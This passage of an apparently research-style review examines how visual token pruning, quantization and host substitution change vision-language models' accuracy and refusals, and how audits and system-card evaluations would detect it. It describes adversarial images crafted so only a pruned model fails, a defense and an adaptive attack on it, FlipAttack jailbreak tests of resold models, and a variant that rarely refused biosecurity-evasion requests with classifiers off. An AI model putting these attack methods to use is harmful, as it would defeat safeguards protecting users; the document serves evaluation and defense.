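The researchers used VisionZip, which keeps some image tokens unchanged and merges the rest into a few new ones. With a limit of 64 tokens, it keeps 54 and creates 10 merged ones. For images that only the pruned model got wrong, they replaced 7.5% of the unchanged tokens (4 of the 54) with tokens that VisionZip had left out, then ran the model again.

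The guided exchange scored each token by how much the probability of the correct answer would rise if that token were strengthened. It then replaced the lowest-scoring kept tokens with the highest-scoring omitted ones. Random exchanges of the same size served as a control.

| Tokens brought in | Tokens removed | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 17.4% |
| Highest-scoring | Random | 33.4% |
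| Random | Lowest-scoring | 28.0% |
| Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring | 42.0% |

The guided exchange corrected more than twice as many failures as the random one, so it matters which tokens are kept as well as how many. In many cases, the altered image still contained enough information for a correct answer, but the pruned model didn't receive it. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* similarly found that restoring a missing object's tokens corrected most of the errors on unaltered images.

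The benefits of adding helpful tokens and removing unhelpful ones depended on how many tokens the model kept. With 32 tokens, adding helpful ones corrected an additional 18.6% of failures on average, while removing unhelpful ones corrected only an additional 3.8%. With 192 tokens, the figures were 12.6% and 15.9%. A heavily pruned model mainly lacks evidence, whereas in a lightly pruned one, missing evidence and irrelevant or misleading tokens seem to matter about equally.

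Restoring helpful tokens also tended to work better when the alteration had changed their content less. The average benefit was 20.5 points for the least changed third and 10.3 points for the most changed third, but the two groups barely differed with 64 tokens.

The guided exchange can't be used as a repair because it requires knowing the correct answer. That knowledge may also inflate its success, since choosing tokens that favor the right answer could correct any close decision, whatever caused the error. Many of these decisions probably were close, given that random exchanges corrected one failure in six. Applying the same exchange to ordinary mistakes on clean images would show how much of the 42% is specific to altered images. The test also covers only one model and one pruning method, and its images came from an earlier technique that doesn't target pruning.

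### Two other measurements

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, first measured the effect in January 2026. They compared average accuracy instead of pairing answers. On POPE, with FastV keeping 20% of the tokens, LLaVA's results were:

| Images | All tokens | 20% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.8% | 88.4% |
| Random noise | 95.5% | 79.1% |
| Altered | 92.0% | 36.3% |

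On the altered images, the full model kept 94% of its clean accuracy and the pruned model kept 41%, a gap of 53 points. This gap averaged 47.6 points across all the models, datasets and pruning methods. Random noise of the same maximum size produced an average gap of 2.4 points, so an arbitrary change of that size does much less harm.

These alterations could be eight times as large as those in the September study. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knew the model and its pruning settings. When the attacker knew neither, the average gap was still 30 points, but the alterations were even larger.

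Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of tokens caused the errors. They added random noise to images but made the pruning method use the token ranking from the clean versions. Accuracy returned almost to its level on clean images. This supports the token-exchange result without relying on the correct answer, although the test used random noise rather than deliberate alterations.

In *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) limited changes to 2 color levels and used only questions that LLaVA-1.5 could not answer from a black image. For each combination of dataset and pruning method, they chose the smallest number of tokens that preserved at least 80% of clean accuracy. The full model kept 96.3% of its accuracy on the altered images, while the pruned model failed on 22.1% of the eligible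 questions. Their measure also excludes images that cause errors in the full model, so the four-image example above would give 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 3.

Much of the 22.1% may be ordinary instability. When Yan and colleagues altered images without trying to change which tokens were kept, the pruned model still failed on 14.5% of eligible questions. Their LLaVA test also differs from normal use because they filled the dropped positions with copies of the kept tokens before passing the sequence to the language model.

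Rates were higher on newer models, at 46.4% for Qwen3.5-9B and 40.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, but these models had been pruned to an extreme degree, keeping one ninth or one eighteenth of the tokens. Pruning alone had reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy from 89.6% to 65.1%. The effect also appears with milder pruning. With a third of the tokens, Qwen3.5 scored 80.7% on clean images and 72.5% on altered ones, a difference of 8.2 points, compared with 0.6 points without pruning.

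The size of the effect depends heavily on the setup. Li et al. and Yan et al. both retested the January technique on LLaVA-1.5 with smaller alterations. Li et al. measured a failure rate of 3.2%, while Yan et al. measured 15.7% even though they allowed alterations only half as large. The studies found that some altered images fool only the pruned model, but none of the rates predicts how often this would happen in practice.

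### Why the results don't extend to refusal

Li and colleagues state that they measure whether answers are correct, not whether they are safe. Giving a wrong answer about a street sign is different from complying with a harmful request, and a full model that still answers correctly may not have kept its safety behavior.

The same paired method would work for refusal. Researchers would start with harmful requests that both models refuse with the clean image, then alter the images and count the requests that only the compressed model answers. The result is hard to predict, because pruning could remove either the information that triggers a refusal or the information the model needs to answer.

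Existing jailbreak tests of pruned models had mixed results and don't settle this. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues used images altered to affect which tokens the model keeps, and Wang and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who doesn't know how the model prunes. An attacker who does know might achieve more, but no published study appears to have tested this.

### Detection and defenses

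Yan and colleagues tried three ways of detecting their altered images, with each detector set to flag 5% of harmless ones by mistake.

| Detector | What it checks | Altered images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | Whether small transformations of the image change the model's score | 2.4% |
| Mahalanobis-Max | How far the image's features lie from those of normal images | 13.4% |
| ML-ATD | Activations in the vision encoder, projector and language model | 49.7% |

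Feature Squeezing did worse than flagging 5% of images at random. It ran on the full model, which handles these images almost normally, so it had little to detect. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that detection based on shifts in the model's predictions performed close to chance.

ML-ATD did much better, but the researchers had fitted it to examples of a closely related attack. If 10 of 10,000 uploaded images were altered, it would catch about 5 and wrongly flag about 500 harmless ones. Comparing the full and pruned models' answers on every image would expose the failures directly, but would take more computation than running the full model alone.

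Removing suspicious parts of the image is a poor defense. When Zhang and colleagues removed the regions that LLaVA ranked as most important, the pruned model's accuracy on altered images rose from 33.7% to 66.9%, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 84.1% to 65.5% because those regions usually contain what the question is about. Removing the regions that another model ranked as least important preserved most of the clean accuracy but raised accuracy on altered images only to 39.8%, about the same as removing random regions.

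A more promising approach is to make the choice of tokens more stable. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) groups similar tokens while limiting the influence of outliers, then reduces the noise in the tokens it keeps. This method outperformed other pruning methods on images with moderate to heavy noise, but noise is easier to handle than deliberate alterations.

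Li and colleagues designed a defense against deliberate alterations. It makes three copies of the image, shifted by 7 pixels (half the width of a visual token) horizontally, vertically or both. It then ranks the tokens in the original and in each copy, and keeps those with the best average rank:

q̄_i = (1/4) · Σ_v [1 − (r_i^(v) − 1)/(N − 1)]

Here r_i^(v) is token i's rank in version v and N is the number of tokens, so a token that always ranks first scores 1 and one that always ranks last scores 0. Suppose a token showing the relevant object scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91 in the four versions, while a background token whose rank the alteration has raised scores 0.99, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Ordinary pruning would rank the background token higher, but the defense ranks the object token higher because its average is 0.92, compared with 0.51 for the background token.

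This works because the promoted tokens rarely rank highly in more than one version of the image. When 32 tokens were kept, 88% of the promoted tokens were selected in only one of the four versions. On LLaVA-1.5 with VisionZip, the defense reduced the average compression-specific failure rate from 18.2% to 3.4% and changed average clean accuracy by at most about half a point on any dataset. The vision encoder processes four images instead of one, but the language model needs no extra computation.

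The protection was much weaker against an attacker who knew about the defense. When Li and colleagues prepared new images with the four versions in mind, the failure rate with the defense rose to 12.7%. The same images had a failure rate of 17.0% without the defense, so it prevented only about a quarter of the failures.

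## Observations of deployed systems: is the tested model the one that runs?

The experiments described so far began with a known model and a known shortcut, but people who use a deployed model often know neither. Many reach it through an API, which sends their prompt to a provider's computers and returns the reply, so they can't inspect the weights. Researchers therefore have to compare replies. Their audits show that served models often differ from the published ones, but rarely show why. Most audits used only text prompts, and few measured how the model responds to harmful requests.

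### Comparing hosts with the published weights

Open-weight models are the easiest to check because anyone can run the official weights and use the replies as a reference. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used this method to test four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider) across nine providers.

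In one of their tests, each endpoint and the reference model continued 25 passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each. The researchers then measured how often two replies to the same passage had the same character in the same position. If P is the reference and Q is the endpoint, the distance between them is

D = k(P, P) + k(Q, Q) − 2 · k(P, Q)

Here k is the average agreement between two replies from the sources in brackets. Suppose two replies from the same source agree at 40% of positions, but a reference reply and an endpoint reply agree at only 30%. Then D is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. If both sources were the same model, mixed pairs would agree as often as same-source pairs, and D would be close to zero.

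Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The output of Perplexity's Llama-3-8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's does.

A failure doesn't show that the provider compressed the model. Perplexity's replies seemed less varied than the reference model's, which could come from a sampling setting or altered weights. Passing doesn't rule out compression either. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all its endpoints passed. (The study discloses that one of its researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI.) In simulations, the test detected a typical distortion 77% of the time when comparing tokens, but it was less sensitive when comparing ordinary text, which is what many APIs return.

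More reliable detection requires information beyond ordinary replies, such as the provider's random seed. *DiFR* (2025) uses that seed to run a trusted copy of the model and compares each token with the copy's prediction. It distinguished 4-bit from full-precision models almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

### Differences with other causes

Some developers check for themselves how other companies host their models. Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, found widespread differences between its own service and those of other providers. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores users reported came from incorrect sampling settings.

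Moonshot's earlier tool, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, counts how often each host's copy of a model calls external tools. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its Turbo service and 1,703 on Fireworks. The Fireworks count was 13% below the standard service's, while Moonshot's own two services differed by only about 1%, but the cause can't be determined from these counts. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* links similar problems with Kimi K2 to outdated chat templates, not compression. A template error could also affect safety, since changing the template altered attack success in the text-only distillation tests.

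The same model's accuracy can differ greatly between providers. The research organization Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GLM-4.6 through 15 providers, using a set of difficult science questions called GPQA Diamond. The Decoder reports that accuracy was around 80% on Together and Fireworks and below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud. The 4-bit models in the earlier hallucination tests lost only a few points of accuracy, so a 40-point gap probably has another cause, such as the host cutting replies short.

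In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, began publishing an index that compares the accuracy of hosted models with that of its own copy of the official weights. The company lists quantization, custom software and bugs as reasons for lost accuracy. Because the index measures accuracy, a hosted model could match the reference copy's score and still refuse less often.

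Changing only a model's settings can make it look like a different model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly asked models to pick an item, such as a letter, number or color, from a short list and compared how often they chose each one. With 250 requests, which cost less than five cents in the cases they priced, this method detected most cases in which one model replaced another. But it sometimes flagged the correct model when only its configuration had changed, at rates that varied by model and setting.

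### Unannounced changes over time

Comparing an endpoint with its past outputs doesn't require the official weights, so it also works for closed models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in total. Every hour, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They suspected a change only when those probabilities shifted far more than usual.

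The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Some changes may have been trivial. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed.

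The method works only if an API returns probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs only the replies. It searches for prompts on which two candidates for the first token are almost tied, so that even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. Earlier text-only studies found that quantization flips close decisions like these most often.

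Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported that it now sent requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct, a different model with about twice as many weights. Any refusal test that an operator had run on the first model would no longer be a test of the model answering its users. The other changes may matter less, because the method can often detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

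### Faults that ordinary evaluations missed

Providers can also change a model's behavior by accident. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two accounts of degraded replies. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers the company's own servers, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers its coding product and related tools.

| Period | What happened | Effect |
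|---|---|---|
| August 5 to September 18, 2025 | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers configured for longer prompts | 0.8% of requests affected at first, 16% at the peak |
| August 25 to September 2, 2025 | A setting on some servers was wrong | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code |
| August 25 to September 12, 2025 | A fast method for finding the likeliest tokens failed | The likeliest token sometimes disappeared |
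| March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Claude Code used less reasoning by default | Users found it less intelligent |
| March 26 to April 10, 2026 | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning | Forgetful and repetitive replies |
| April 16 to 20, 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of replies | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The third fault in 2025 involved an efficiency shortcut. The software used an approximate search to find the most likely next tokens because it is faster than an exact one. Anthropic had accepted possible errors among the least likely tokens, but a compiler bug made the search drop the most likely one. If a model gave "I" (as in "I cannot help") a 90% chance and "Sure" a 10% chance, losing "I" would leave "Sure" as the only choice. Anthropic doesn't report that the bug changed any refusals. It replaced the approximate search with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

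Anthropic says its evaluations, which included safety tests, missed the degradation in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, so someone testing the model there would probably have missed it. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

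In 2026, Anthropic's internal use and evaluations initially failed to reproduce the problems. The instruction to write shorter replies had passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic found the drop only when it ran broader evaluations after release. The 2026 changes did not affect the API, so researchers testing the same models through it would not have encountered them.

Two of these changes, the lower reasoning default and the deletion of old reasoning, were meant to reduce waiting times. Like cache shortening, the deletion forced the model to continue without part of the earlier conversation. Both accounts show that a loss of quality can go unexplained for weeks. Neither gives refusal rates, so they don't show whether safety changed.

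### Responses to harmful requests

The best direct evidence on safety comes from unofficial resellers, which are an extreme case. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three of them. They checked each model's identity by comparing its answers to a set of questions with those of known models, a method that was right 96% of the time in a controlled test. Eleven of 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, for example, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

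The researchers also sent 150 harmful requests, each in four jailbreak forms, to three of the advertised models, and a judge model scored the replies for harmfulness. The official service and the resellers differed most for Gemini-2.5-Flash under FlipAttack, a jailbreak that reverses the request's characters. On one of the two request sets, the official service had a harmfulness score of 0.90, and the resellers scored about 0.67.

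This is probably not a gain in safety. The same resellers' versions answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. A model that performs so badly may also fail to decode the reversed text or write a useful harmful answer. The identity check still recognized all three resellers' versions as Gemini-2.5-Flash, so a matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee that a model behaves like the original.

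In the other direction, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored twice as high as the official model under another attack, but both scores were low (0.04 and 0.02). The audit therefore shows that resellers' safety results can be misleading, not that resold models are generally less safe. It also can't separate the effects of compression from those of model substitution or changed settings.

Test results can differ even when the tester controls the setup. Durner, a software blogger, ran security tests on the open-weight text model gpt-oss-20b on two setups with different graphics processors and serving programs. Some results differed by ten percentage points or more, and either change could be responsible.

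Some disagreement between hosts would occur by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied the random seed and sampling temperature of four text models and found that 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts produced highly unstable refusal decisions. A fair comparison of two hosts would therefore run every harmful prompt several times on each and also compare the reference model with itself.

### Images and copies on users' devices

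A text-only audit can't detect visual token pruning, because a prompt without an image has no visual tokens to drop. It can also miss changes to the parts of the model that process images. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) warns that existing identity checks may not distinguish models that share a language model but have different vision encoders.

*Pixels for Programs?* (2026) notes that providers have different image-processing policies and may divide an image into parts internally. The same weights could therefore receive different visual tokens for the same image, depending on the provider.

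Moonshot's newer verification tool does include images. One of its six tests is OCRBench, the text-reading benchmark on which pruning lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score. Another, MMMU Pro, checks how the host prepares varied images. A host that pruned heavily might fail these two tests, but none of the six measures refusal.

Compressed copies for local use often come from someone other than the original developer. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, observes that most labs leave quantization and format conversion to the community and outside providers. Red Hat, for example, made 4-bit versions of Pixtral and Qwen's vision-language models.

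None of these audits covers phones, cars, robots or medical devices, so they can't show how often such products run a compressed vision-language model. Testing a model that runs entirely on a device requires access to the device or the model file, because there is no public endpoint. A safety result for the original model, or even for another 4-bit copy, is not enough to establish that the device's copy is safe, because text-only experiments found that two 4-bit versions of the same model can differ in how often they refuse. The test has to use the exact file on the device, along with the software that runs it and prepares its images.

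## Would current deployment evaluations detect the change?

Large developers run safety tests with enough prompts to detect a five-point change in refusal rates. Whether they would detect one caused by compression depends on which version of the model they test. Two recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and known risks, don't settle which version was tested. For compressed copies of open models, the published checks tend to cover only accuracy.

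### What two system cards record

In the tests reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra disallowed requests that combine text and images and measured how often its replies were safe. The results were mostly better than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A separate jailbreak test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that attacker models wrote to defeat GPT models. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data.

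Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one set of weights sold with two levels of safeguards. The single-message tests use harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. In the longer tests, another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation toward harm.

The table shows what each company reports about the tested model and its tests of harmful requests.

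| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Names the model | Final snapshot |
| Precision | Does not state | Does not state |
| Visual token budget | Does not state | Does not state |
| Safeguards and system prompt | No production safeguards | No production safeguards; API without a system prompt, and claude.ai with a near-final one |
| Serving hardware and software | Does not state | Does not state |
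| Images in the harmful requests | Yes, in one test | Does not state |
| Tests repeated after compression | Does not state | Does not state |

Each company may run its tests on the same servers that answer its users, in which case the results already include the effect of any compression, or it may test a higher-precision copy. Outside readers can't tell which, so they can't judge whether a later change to the servers makes the results out of date.

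Anthropic uses "final snapshot" to mean the weights at the end of training, but a developer can round those weights, shorten the cache or drop visual tokens afterward.

In Anthropic's tests, 94.67% of Fable 5.1's replies to single harmful requests were harmless when the model had no system prompt. The rate was 99.53% for the same weights on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. A developer who tested only claude.ai could therefore miss a weakness that affects API customers.

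Both companies' main measures would also count incoherent replies as safe, and such replies became common in a heavily pruned LLaVA. Anthropic counts a reply as harmless if it does not facilitate the requested harm, and OpenAI checks that a reply does not violate its policies. The companies do measure how often their models refuse harmless requests, which would help reveal a compressed model that had become more cautious about everything.

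Small differences in setup can also affect published results. On September 22, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because the earlier tests were misconfigured. OpenAI also notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions than those it launched. If an older model's refusals had weakened since launch, a new model would look better by comparison. To measure the effect of compression, a developer therefore needs to keep the original version, or at least its replies.

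### New names get new tests

OpenAI appears to repeat its safety tests when it releases a model under a new name. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 26, 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both have sections on vision and jailbreaks. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* followed on November 17, 2026. A distilled model sold under its own name would probably go through the same process, but a 4-bit copy of an existing model, served under the old name, might not.

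Anthropic sells a faster version of a model under the same name. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, refers readers to a system card for safety results but does not state whether those tests covered fast mode. Fast mode costs twice as much per token, which would fit a method that gives each request more hardware and leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so the extra speed isn't evidence of an approximation.

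Fable 5.2 can also pass a request to another model. For most Claude applications, Anthropic sends requests flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Opus 5. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. Anyone who tests refusal on these subjects should therefore record which model answered.

Fable 5.1's benchmark scores on the same page were measured with safeguards on unless otherwise noted, while the harmful-request rates in the system card come from tests without the production safeguards. This difference is reasonable for describing a product, but testing whether capability and refusal behavior degrade by different amounts requires measuring both in the same setup.

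An outside test shows that direct checks can catch lost refusals before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, describes tests of several variants that shared a checkpoint but had different safeguards. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, and found that an early variant rarely refused requests about evading biological screening when OpenAI's external classifiers were off. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task.

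Variants with the full production safeguards refused the task throughout, so SecureBio would have missed the problem if it had tested only those. This case doesn't involve compression, but if rounding made a model refuse less often, a filter could hide the change in the same way. The change would then matter most where the filter is missing, such as on a phone or a customer's own server.

### Compressed open models and European rules

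Companies that release compressed open models often compare them with the originals, but on ordinary tasks. Red Hat's figure of about 98% for its 4-bit vision-language models refers to accuracy. Qwen's model card for the 8-bit version of Qwen3-VL-8B describes its performance as nearly identical to the original's. Neither claim shows whether the model still refuses harmful requests, because studies of text-only models found that they refused much less often while their quality scores held steady.

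The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, leaves unclear when a compressed model needs new safety tests. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, so many of the small models that people compress for phones probably fall outside it. Under that chapter, developers should update their safety report if a model's capabilities, tendencies or available tools change materially, for example through further training or added computing power. A 4-bit version would call for an update if its behavior had changed materially, but the developer can't know that without testing it.

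Shared benchmarks such as MM-SafetyBench and FigStep supply prompts and a way to score the replies, but the developer decides which model versions to test and when.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a developer gives the same n harmful requests to the full and the compressed model. Let b be the number that only the compressed model complies with, and c the number that only the full model complies with. The change in attack success rate is δ = (b − c)/n, and the share of requests that only one of the models complies with is ψ = (b + c)/n.

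Each prompt adds +1, −1 or 0 to the difference b − c. If compression has no overall effect, the variance of that contribution is ψ. If the true change is δ, the variance is ψ − δ². The number of prompts needed is

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ. For example, if compliance rises by 5 points and 10% of labels change, n is about 312 prompts. About 23 of them would switch to compliance and 8 to refusal.

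The judge's label changed on 8% to 18.5% of prompts for text-only 4-bit models, so 10% and 20% are reasonable planning values. The last column of the table shows what a developer would need without pairing, that is, with a different set of prompts for each model, starting from an attack success rate of 20%. All figures use unrounded multipliers.

| Change in attack success | Paired, 10% of labels change | Paired, 20% of labels change | Separate samples, prompts per model |
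|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 77 | 155 | 294 |
| 5 points | 312 | 626 | 1,094 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,923 | 6,510 |

At ψ = 20%, a paired test for a 5-point change needs 1,252 replies across the two models, compared with 2,188 for separate samples. Pairing requires the developer to keep the label for every prompt, but this takes almost no extra effort.

Most benchmarks in use are large enough to detect changes of about 4 to 10 points. The next table gives the smallest change that a paired test would detect 80% of the time, assuming the prompts are independent.

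| Test | Prompts | 10% of labels change | 20% of labels change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's influence-operation conversations | 160 | 7.0 points | 9.8 points |
| Cache-shortening test by Chen, Zhou and colleagues | 200 | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| JailBreakV-28K subset used by Wang and colleagues | 280 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| VLMSafe-420 | 420 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| FigStep | 500 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench, small version | 504 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
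| SafeBench and Ch³Ef combined, used by Li, Yi and colleagues | 968 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

These figures are optimistic for several of the tests. Anthropic's influence-operation test runs ten conversations for each of 16 scenarios, and the simulated user can respond differently to each model. The two models therefore wouldn't receive identical prompts unless the testers fixed the user's messages in advance.

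MM-SafetyBench's repeated questions cause a similar problem. If the changes for a question's three images have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is

n_eff = n / (1 + 2ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the small version's 504 pairs contain as much information as 252 independent ones. That is too few to reliably detect a 5-point change, even if only 10% of labels change.

Breaking the results down by subject reduces precision further. The small version has about 39 pairs in each of its 13 scenarios. If 20% of labels change, the smallest detectable change in a single scenario would be about 20 points. A developer who cares about one subject, such as weapons, needs several hundred prompts on that subject.

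Most published studies of compressed vision-language models report only rates, so readers can't use the paired calculation. If the two runs are treated as independent samples of 504 prompts each, with a starting rate of 20%, the smallest reliably detectable change is about 7.5 percentage points. Releasing the prompt-level labels would let readers apply the paired calculation to existing studies without new experiments.

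Anthropic's single-message test appears much more precise. If the margin of ±0.73 points around Fable 5.1's harmless rate is a 95% interval from independent replies, it corresponds to about 3,600 replies. Two runs of that size could detect a change of about 1.5 points, even without pairing. Sample size is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a company like Anthropic.

### Rare failures and repeated attacks

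The calculation is different for a safer model because few of its labels can change. Suppose compression raises compliance from 1% to 3%, with 2.5% of prompts switching to compliance and 0.5% switching to refusal. The formula then gives 587 prompts as the number needed to detect this change. Compliance rises by only two points, but the compressed model complies three times as often. The change would count as minor under a fixed tolerance of two or five points, so a developer of a very safe model should also report the ratio of the two compliance rates.

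OpenAI uses another measure that magnifies small changes. An adaptive attacker gets several attempts at a harmful request, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the model passes a 50-attempt test with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. At 2% per attempt, the probability falls to about 36.4%, so a one-point change per attempt lowers the pass rate by about 24 points.

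Allowing repeated attempts doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed to detect the change. A test with one attempt per request would need about 2,300 requests per model to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate. With up to 50 attempts per request, about 67 requests would be enough, but that could mean 3,350 attempts per model. The repeated test is still useful because it shows what the change would mean for a persistent attacker.

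### Showing that nothing important changed

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish that compression is harmless, because a small test can miss a real loss. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content in the image test, but that the decline was not statistically significant, which means only that chance could explain it.

A developer who wants to rule out an important change needs an equivalence test. The developer first chooses a margin, Δ, and then checks that the 90% interval for the change lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. If the true change is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires

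n = ψ(1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ²

A margin of 5 points requires 343 prompts at ψ = 10% and 686 at ψ = 20%. A margin of 2 points requires about 2,140 and 4,280, respectively. Kadadekar recommends this kind of test for certifying a particular quantized version, because the study's own tolerances were practical cutoffs.

The same requirement applies to claims that capability held steady. When Rehman and Shafique rounded InternVL3 to 4 bits, 7.8% of its answers on MMStar switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At that rate, showing that capability had moved by less than two percentage points would take about 1,670 questions, slightly more than the 1,500 in MMStar. A developer therefore needs large tests of both capability and safety before claiming that refusal fell more than capability.

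### Missed changes and the tests that reveal them

The next table lists the ways a change can stay hidden. Its estimates of the testing required assume 626 prompts, enough to detect a 5-percentage-point change when 20% of labels differ between the two versions. Each comparison takes 1,252 replies because both versions answer every prompt.

| How the change stays hidden | Test that reveals it | Added cost |
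|---|---|---|
| The developer checks only capability | Harmful requests on both versions | 1,252 replies |
| An average combines several benchmarks | A separate result for each benchmark | 1,252 replies per benchmark |
| Opposite changes cancel within one benchmark | A count of prompts that changed in each direction | None, if the labels are saved |
| Keywords decide what counts as a refusal | A judge model, with human labels for the changed pairs | 1,252 judgments and about four hours of human work |
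| Incoherent replies count as safe | A separate label for incoherent replies | A longer instruction to the judge |
| The developer tests only the full model | The same prompts on each served version | 626 replies per version |
| The harmful requests contain no images | Requests with the harmful part in the image | 1,252 replies |
| A filter blocks what the model would have answered | The same prompts with the filter off | 1,252 replies |

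The estimate for human work assumes two minutes per pair. If 20% of labels change, a person has to read about 125 pairs. They also need to check some pairs whose labels didn't change, because a judge can make the same mistake about both versions.

Reporting each benchmark separately matters because one method can cause large, opposite changes on different jailbreak sets, as FastV did. A developer with a limited budget would learn more from two sets that work differently, such as FigStep and a text-based jailbreak set, than from twice as many prompts of one kind.

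Comparing a keyword count with a judge takes little extra work, since both can score the same replies, and a large gap between them is a warning sign. In the text-only survey, Kadadekar flags any version for which the two refusal rates differ by at least 20 percentage points. A smaller gap doesn't prove that either method is right. The second judge in that study agreed with the first on 91.1% of plain harmful requests but only 86.1% of replies in the jailbreak test, so jailbreak results need more human checking.

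Kadadekar also recommends running quality and safety tests in parallel instead of starting with quality. After direct safety tests and a cross-check between judges, the study's protocol rejected 9 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions and none of the 16 versions in llama.cpp formats of about five bits or more. These results are for small text-only models, but they show that the safety test would have changed which versions a developer released.

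Testing only the full model is the hardest of these problems for outsiders to fix, because the version behind an API can differ from the published one. The provider can run both versions, so it is best placed to do the paired test.

Even a test of the served version can miss failures that appear only with altered images, like those Li and colleagues found in pruned models. A similar test for refusal would take more work than the ones in the table, because the testers would first have to alter each image.

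### The price of a full comparison

A thorough but ordinary comparison would use three versions of a model: the full one, the served one and an 8-bit control that shows how many labels change with very slight rounding. Sending 626 text requests and 626 image requests to each version would produce 3,756 replies.

Judging the whole set would cost only about $105, even with an expensive model like Fable 5.2. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for it, so a judgment that uses 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 2.8 cents. Fable 5.2 may be a poor choice for this job, however, because its safeguards could block some requests about weapons or hacking or send them to another model. A judge without that fallback would give more consistent labels.

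Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests looking for ways around Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. The paired comparison needs fewer requests and can run automatically.

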